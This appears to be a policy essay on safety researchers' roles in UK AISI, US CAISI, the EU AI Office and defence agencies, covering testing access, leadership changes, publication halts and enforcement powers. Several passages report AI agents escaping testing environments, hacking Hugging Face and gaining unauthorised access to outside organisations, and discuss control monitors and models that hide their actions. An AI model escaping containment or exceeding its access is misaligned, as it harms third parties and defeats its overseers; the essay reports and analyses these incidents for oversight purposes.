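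The AISI achievement with the best evidence is Inspect, its free software for testing language models. Inspect manages the prompts, lets a model use tools, runs conversations over several turns and can have another model grade the answers. AISI released it in spring 2024. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the US. TIME also found it popular with businesses and other governments. Evaluators would have found or written another tool without it, but sharing one makes their results easier to compare. Other people could also keep using Inspect if AISI lost its access to new models.

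AISI says that by February 2026 its Alignment Project had chosen 60 outside alignment research projects to fund, and that new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. These grants are easy to verify in principle, but their value is harder to establish, because some of the researchers might have found money elsewhere and it is too early to judge their results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because this could overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most valuable asset.

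The Seoul commitments are voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Irving writes that colleagues asked him to contribute to the wording within days of his arrival, to get the technical details right. An alignment researcher could well have caught mistakes that diplomats would miss, but outsiders can't tell what Irving changed without seeing the drafts.

The claim that AISI finds flaws in AI models matters most for safety and is hard to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, write that AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before release. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed in their release documents that AISI tested some models in advance, but this doesn't show that the flaws were fixed. In January 2025 TIME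 noted that AISI often didn't publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. AISI could publish how many flaws it reported each year and how many developers fixed, without describing the flaws themselves.

This number is easy to confuse with a much larger one in government publicity. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that officials found and fixed more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own computer systems. Those results came from two pilots that used AI for cyber defence, and the Cabinet Office does not credit them to AISI's model testing.

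The last row of the table concerns AI control, the oversight of AI systems that may not behave as intended. When AISI began this research, Irving writes, no developer had control defences, so one AISI team had to simulate them while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors that review what their AI agents have done, and AISI now tests some companies' monitors for weaknesses. Irving does not claim that AISI caused the change, and the companies had their own reasons for it.

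AISI has also helped close knowledge gaps elsewhere in government. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, says training he developed with a colleague has reached over 400 civil servants (*GovInsider's Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*). Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute in 2026. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, told the New York Times that AISI had become a template for others.

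### What a senior researcher could do there

Irving wrote one essay about joining AISI and another about leaving it. In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he says that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, and that governments needed to know this to coordinate a safer path. He also expected to have more influence at AISI than on a company's safety team, because so few senior technical people worked close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed.

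He was largely free to choose his work. Before joining, he asked what he would do if other people were already handling evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with ideas. He settled mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. At first they took up about 80% of his technical advising. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment, his specialism by then, and the rest across most of AISI's research teams. He also advised on policy and joined the UK delegation in Seoul. His experience suggests that a government may value a senior researcher more for broad judgement than for original research.

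Irving's opportunities also depended on politics. In 2024 he thought AISI had "enormous levers" to create safe and useful options for governments. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he writes that the range of options then seemed to shrink for a while before it "expanded enormously".

Irving reports that bureaucratic friction has "in many ways reduced over time", because people in government give more freedom to a team that has produced results. He gives no example of a rule that changed, but Wallich says AISI piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while still holding interviews and meeting oversight standards. Wallich also describes rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, and says that even name-blind recruitment can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. Both accounts could be true if AISI won some exemptions for itself while the wider civil service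 changed little.

Both of Irving's essays encourage readers to apply for jobs at AISI, and AISI published the first one, so he is unlikely to dwell on disappointments in them. He does admit that he was wrong about one thing, which was assuming he would be setting technical safety research aside. His account is good evidence of how a senior researcher spent his time, but weaker evidence of what governments did differently as a result.

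### Consent, power and secrecy

Another government can interrupt AISI's voluntary access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI got its access back after 17 days. AISI had published its Mythos results six days after the model's announcement, and a 17-day delay would have made them much less useful.

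AISI depends on the companies' consent, which also affects how hard it can push them. According to TIME, officials came to believe during the dispute over model weights that keeping the companies friendly was far more important than antagonising them. Irving told the magazine that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

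AISI's access also has limits. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build the top models, while AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Irving said in 2025 that AISI's tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out, and Wallich points out that some risks appear only once people are using a system. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online. AISI disclosed this, along with gaps in its monitoring, in its *Incident Report* (2026).

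AISI cannot stop a model's release, even if it finds a serious danger. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Asked about giving AISI binding regulatory functions, the government said in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Narayan said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". He told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

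AISI's achievements are harder to judge because it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to do this when the research explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, but the secrecy would also hide warnings that companies or ministers ignored. Irving writes that a lot of AISI's influence is behind the scenes, "and I assure you it is happening". Members of Parliament could examine such claims in private, but the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a confirmation.

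## What happened to the US institute when the government changed?

The US institute lost two leaders within three months in 2026, and officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Its British counterpart, AISI, was founded at the same time to do much the same work, and it kept growing while Britain had three prime ministers and a change of governing party.

President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025, five months after President Trump took office, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according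 to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

### Christiano's appointment

The best-known safety researcher to join the institute was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. In 2024, when his appointment was expected but not yet official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone.

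VentureBeat based its story on "at least two" anonymous people with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to resign or whether anyone had resigned, so the discontent could have been widespread or limited to a couple of scientists.

Some unease at NIST was likely, though. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks set by Biden's executive order, such as work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he said he understood the scientists' apprehension, because NIST was used to methodical measurement and now had to test for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He argued that the order's deadlines required quick hiring. In December 2023, members of Congress from both parties had criticised NIST for planning research grants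 without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, which has links to effective altruism.

Christiano got the job despite the reported resistance. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says he was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, and that the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. His technical post has been much more secure than the director's.

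### The first months under Trump

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 after a year in the post. Under her, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This kind of access continued after she left, and by May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

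The threat to the staff looked more serious. The administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, and Lawfare cited an Axios report that this might "gut" the institute. US agencies can dismiss staff much more easily during probation, which typically lasts a year. Fortune (2025) noted that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Researchers who join a new body therefore risk losing their jobs whatever they study, because a new government that wants to cut jobs quickly will start with recent hires, who make up most of a new body's staff.

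Both articles described planned cuts, so they don't show how many of the institute's researchers lost their jobs. The institute survived, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer in 2026 that it was continuing its testing and research as it had under Biden.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was out within days, and accounts differ on whether he had properly started the job, who made the decision and why.

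According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported the Commerce Department's version in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, which says that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, and a note at the end records the change.

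The department gave no reason for changing its mind. Press accounts, citing unnamed sources, attribute the change to hostility to Anthropic. That is the likelier explanation, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, kept his post, so the objection was apparently to Anthropic and not to AI company experience in general.

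CAISI lost a director who knew from the inside how two of the leading companies work. His replacement, Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. But in its April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, the department called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention that the post was temporary.

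In a letter to the Commerce Department that August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, cited public reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but the same letter also said that Fall had resigned. The evidence that Fall was forced out is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre continued its technical work without a full-time leader and published a new evaluation three days after Fall resigned.

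### The halt to publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

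The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

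As with AISI's research, security is a good reason to withhold dangerous details but a weaker reason to withhold every report. AISI had published its Mythos scores in April.

The halt was also narrower in practice than the press reports implied. On 8 July CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. On 23 July it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

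American models appear in the Kimi K3 report only for comparison. The testers ran them with some safeguards switched off, which suggests that the companies were still giving at least one of the two institutes special access. By early December, NIST had listed no model evaluation newer than that report among its updates. The same list includes a spring evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, so CAISI was already publishing on Chinese models before the halt. The public lost the prospect of independent government findings about the American models that most affect them.

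Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have narrowed. An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, included censorship among its main findings. Khanna complained that the latest evaluations had dropped the subject, and the Kimi K3 report does cover only cyber abilities. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate".

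CAISI still publishes guidance and methods, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". In October, CAISI issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains voluntary advice on AI agents that act outside their instructions. Later in November, CAISI asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model's help improves what people can do.

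In May the Commerce Department had also removed, without giving a reason, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Who listened to the tests?

Internal testing can still protect people if the officials who make decisions use the results. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

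Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had not usually taken part in everyday AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convinced her that Mythos could affect the financial sector, and she helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. No official or company had a legal duty to act on what CAISI knew.

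Both parties protested the halt. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI. The full letter is in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

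Khanna's letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) released on 13 August, was sharper. He asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the missing web page and the blocked reports, and to reply by 1 September. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had also called for a stronger centre.

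Budd and Khanna both relied heavily on competition with China. That may have been the argument most likely to work on this administration, but it gives CAISI more reason to report on Chinese models than on American ones.

### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been April, the month Burns lost the job and two months before the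 halt to publication.

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. The two stories may describe the same arrangement, but moving three officials is a smaller change than having the whole centre answer to the president's staff.

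Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding. Officials had already muted the centre in June, while it still formally answered to the Commerce Department, so answering to the department had not protected it.

Others argue that working closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is a good one, because CAISI's evaluations counted for little when Trump's advisers were deciding about Mythos, and officials who work beside those advisers have a better chance of being heard. Burnham similarly moved AISI closer to the centre of government, but AISI still publishes its findings. If CAISI's staff advise the White House in private and the White House ignores them, nobody outside will know.

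Less evidence supports the hope of more money. The Associated Press put CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, the same amount Senator Chuck Schumer announced for starting the institute in 2024.

### How do CAISI and AISI compare?

Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The figures differ mainly because Transformer counted a loan. AISI's budget is £66 million, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The Associated Press counted only CAISI's $10 million from Congress, which makes AISI's budget between eight and nine times as large. Transformer added half of a $10 million loan that covers two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million and the ratio to 5.9. The higher ratio is the better guide to CAISI's long-term funding, because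 the loan will run out.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $88 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | Over three times CAISI's | Under a third of AISI's |
| Permanent director in November 2026 | Yes | No |
| Flaws credited to it in company documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |
| Model evaluations published since June 2026 | Still publishes its findings | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese |

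If AISI has 5.9 times CAISI's money and over three times its staff, it has at most about twice as much to spend per person. The gap in credited flaws is wider than that. Credited flaws are all that outsiders can count, but they are a poor measure of CAISI's work because companies choose what to put in those documents and CAISI may report flaws privately.

Comparing CAISI with AISI can't show whether the change of government caused CAISI's troubles, because other differences between the two cases could also explain them, alone or in combination. AISI has more money, and the British government has had no feud like the one between Trump's administration and Anthropic. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a critical report from CAISI could embarrass a domestic industry that the president is promoting. The two countries also have different systems of government.

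The timing also counts against explaining CAISI's losses by the change of government alone. The worst losses came between April and July 2026, more than a year after Trump took office, when Mythos had made model testing a concern for the president's closest advisers. CAISI may have lost its freedom because its subject became important. Britain changed its governing party in 2024, and AISI's work continued. Comparing CAISI with other parts of NIST under Trump, and with AI institutes in other countries that have changed governments, would help to tell these explanations apart.

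### What would protect CAISI from political control?

CAISI's duties are not written into law, so the executive branch can redefine or close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June 2026, would write its existing role into law, which would make CAISI harder to abolish. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has also called for making it a permanent unit of NIST.

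A law establishing the institute would have addressed the fear in 2025 that it might disappear, but it would not have protected staff on probation. NIST has been established in law since 1901, and its new employees still faced dismissal. AISI has lasted without a law of its own, so a statute isn't always necessary.

Secure funding would let CAISI hire more people and plan beyond a two-year loan. The same bill would raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this sum CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, slightly more than AISI receives. More money might have narrowed the gap in output, but it would not have saved Burns's job or kept the reports public. Congress would also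 have to protect the money for several years, because politicians could use each annual budget to punish unwelcome findings.

Fixed terms for directors are meant to prevent removals like Burns's, but Transformer's account of the bills mentions no such proposal. A term would have helped Burns only if it had already begun, and the Commerce Department maintains that he was still being onboarded. The law would also have to limit the grounds for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A fixed term would not have stopped Fall from resigning, though a deadline for naming a successor might have made the department fill the vacancy.

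A duty to publish would have addressed the June instruction most directly, but it too is missing from Transformer's account of the bills. The duty would need an exception for dangerous details, which officials could stretch to cover whole reports. Congress could limit this by requiring CAISI to announce every completed evaluation, publish a summary by a set date, and send anything it withheld to a committee with written reasons. Ministers or White House staff could still ignore the findings, but they could not easily hide that they had received them. Companies give CAISI access voluntarily, however, and some might refuse if they knew that bad results would become public.

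## What can safety researchers do inside a regulator?

A regulator can compel companies to cooperate through its staff, whereas AISI and CAISI need companies' consent to test new models. Its staff also work out what vague legal duties mean in practice, build cases and prepare fines. The main example of such a regulator is the European Commission's AI Office.

### Powers that escalate

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three stages of the office's powers. The office can first demand technical documents, summaries of training data and safety reports. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access, which can include source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The Commission can enforce these demands with fines,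 which for Alphabet, Google's parent company, could exceed €9 billion.

| Situation | At AISI | At the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff want information | They ask the company | They can demand it |
| Staff want to test a model | The company must agree | The company must give access |
| Staff find a serious risk | They warn the company and ministers | They can seek an order to fix, restrict or recall the model |
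| The company disagrees | The company decides | The Commission decides, and the company can go to court |

Many cases may end in negotiation. The office can open a "structured dialogue" in which a company offers to change its practices, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. A safety researcher could be very useful at this point, because lawyers can draft a promise to monitor a model more closely but may not be able to judge whether the monitoring would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

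Researchers at a regulator are also more constrained than those at AISI, who can publish a finding along with their doubts about it. A regulator's finding has to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers, and the regulator's staff can say little in public about an open case.

### What has the office done so far?

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office sent its first requests in late August, asking some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second that exposes the company to a fine.

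Two incidents that summer gave the office a harder case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

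Outside scientists contributed questions to those requests, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms. The office asked the companies about each time a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

The enforcement actions known so far are all requests for information, but it is too early to take this as a sign of timidity. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

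### Who works there, and how do they get in?

In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The number who came from the AI safety field is not public. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, about half the two teams' current combined size.

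Most newcomers would join as contract staff. The European Commission offers them one year at first, with extensions up to a total of six. They must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a computer-based test. Applicants go into a database, which the office searches when a post opens, and passing the test does not guarantee an offer. A researcher with an offer from an AI company may not wait. A complex investigation could outlast a one-year contract, and the six-year limit will eventually force out people who know the office's longest-running cases.

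Commission departments can also take on seconded national experts, usually civil servants whose home government keeps paying them. This route suits someone working at a national AI institute better than someone at a nonprofit.

Researchers can also advise the office without working there full-time. The office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). He also sits on its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists several prominent safety researchers as members, including Yoshua Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The panel also includes citizens of the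 US, Canada and China, so the office can get advice from people it could not hire as contract staff.

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The office decides whether to act on the alert and can use it as grounds to evaluate a model. A researcher on the panel can therefore help start a legal process without leaving a university, but must sign a confidentiality declaration.

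### How did a rule on outside testing take shape?

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, and the Code of Practice supplies much of the detail that the Act leaves open. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they are following the law. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

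The Commission appointed thirteen outside experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants commented on drafts. CeSIA's head, Charbel-Raphael, says in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that officials originally planned to involve only industry, and that somebody working behind the scenes got civil society included. He doesn't identify the person or give evidence. If he is right, officials made one of the most important decisions about the Code before drafting began.

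One of the Code's central safety rules concerns independent testing. The experts wanted outsiders to test models too, because a company has a reason to be lenient when it tests its own. Companies pushed back against the Code early. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists workshops for AI providers among the sources of feedback for the next version, alongside a survey and working groups open to others.

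The third draft, published in March 2025, still called for independent experts to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, according to a summary by the trade body techUK (2025). Some industry groups objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments, the law firm Slaughter and May reports in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. In June, Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell and more than 40 other academics and organisations supported external assessments. Their letter to the Commission's president warned that leading companies had cut back their safety testing, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*.

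The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the rule with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The rule also covers only model evaluations, which are narrower than the risk assessments that industry groups had criticised.

The experts seem to have preserved the principle, while companies got it narrowed, but outsiders can't tell who asked for which change without the records of the final negotiations. Five members of the European Parliament complained that weaker provisions on risk assessment were added at the last minute. They said that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

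Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, also complained about the companies' access. In April, Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion, based on interviews and lobbying papers, that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting. In June the two groups prepared a complaint that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Euronews. The groups are not neutral, but the second draft also mentions the separate workshops for providers. Officials had a good reason to hold these workshops, since companies know most about their own models and the Code would achieve little if no company signed.

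Officials are still shaping the rule by deciding who counts as a qualified evaluator. If very few people qualify, more companies can say they looked and found nobody. The office has already published a report on the question, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop that the office will hold in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", a stronger kind of outside testing. In these evaluations, independent evaluators get almost the same access as employees to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop will discuss what evaluators may publish, when a company may redact their reports, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. An official who understands these tests could change a rule that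 companies satisfy with a brief check into one that lets outsiders examine a model closely.

The small size of the field creates a conflict of interest. The call cites a proposal by Apollo Research as an example of what to submit, and Apollo's head sits on the panel that advises the office. Testing organisations have useful experience, but they stand to gain work from the rules. The Commission publishes panel members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least check for such ties.

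### What can't the AI Office do?

The AI Act doesn't cover military uses of AI. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents outside the office's authority. If they are right, the office has the least power when a company may be handling its most dangerous models. Charbel-Raphael similarly says Mythos fell outside the Act because Anthropic had not put it on the European market.

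The office's remit also leaves out much of the economic and political harm that builds up slowly. The Commission lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of systemic risks, but not mass job loss.

Hiring has been slow. The office had just over 125 staff when Transformer wrote about its recruitment problems, and it wanted 35 more by the end of that year. It still had only 145 in July 2026. Its work grew again that month, when an amending law gave it sole responsibility for AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit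 SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus for now on the few companies that build the most capable models.

Even a well-staffed AI Office would depend on political decisions, because the Commission imposes the fines. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most of the companies the AI Office supervises most closely are American, so the Commission could shelve even a strong case to avoid a trade dispute. A minister can also ignore AISI, but shelving a case would waste the months that the regulator's staff had spent gathering evidence.

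### Would a US regulator be able to hire?

The US has no equivalent of the AI Office. Among US agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most useful powers. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to hand over documents. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children.

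A safety researcher at the FTC could compare a company's public statements about its testing with its internal records. The researcher could also tell whether the company had chosen an easy test to support a reassuring claim, which few lawyers could do. But the agency's main job is to protect consumers and competition, so its powers are better suited to dealing with misleading safety promises than with a dangerous model that a company never releases. The FTC is also vulnerable to political control, as Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025.

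Several bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would go further. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A year-long violation could cost up to about $91 million, roughly a hundredth of the maximum EU fine for Alphabet. Other proposals for a federal regulator include the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

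The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models that a company uses internally and may never release. The EU's powers over such models are its most doubtful. The Act's arrangement resembles the embedded evaluations that the AI Office is studying, except that the evaluators would work for the government.

These evaluators would need to run tests, read training records and logs, and notice when a company has left something out. They would also need colleagues who can turn a technical concern into a legal case, which is why the AI Office is recruiting lawyers, paralegals and operations staff alongside technologists.

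Four evaluators at each of five companies would make 20, which is manageable. That is already more than half the size of the AI Office's safety team, though, and replacements would add to the number. Pay is a bigger problem, because most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000. AISI has shown that some excellent people will accept far less than a company would pay them, especially if the government tops up their salaries. Access to internal models might also attract them.

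The best candidates would often have worked at the companies they would inspect. That background raises a fair worry about divided loyalty, and it is apparently why Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI. Excluding everyone who has it would leave few people who know how a frontier model is built. A ban of a few years on inspecting a former employer would be more workable.

A new regulator would probably recruit first from CAISI, which already employs some of the government's best AI testers. A board in the Commerce Department could do this easily, since CAISI belongs to the same department. Unless Congress also paid for new staff, this recruitment would weaken CAISI.

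## What can safety researchers do inside defence and intelligence agencies?

The AI Office has no authority over military uses of AI. The people who can change how armies use AI work mostly in defence ministries and intelligence agencies. These institutions also know the most about foreign spies who want to steal AI models, and about how AI might change the way states threaten or fight each other. They can run tests that require classified information.

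AISI's testers can't put classified information into companies' models, so they ask about a harmless virus, but someone with a security clearance and a secure computer can ask about a dangerous one. In the US, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with AI companies support testing in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Companies often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from across government may take part. A specialist at a defence agency could therefore help test a frontier model without moving to CAISI.

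Encryption is the clearest public example of a risk that these agencies handled early. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government networks, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company paused. The public learned of the problem only in December, so for months a safety researcher outside the companies and the government could have done nothing about it.

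### Four kinds of post

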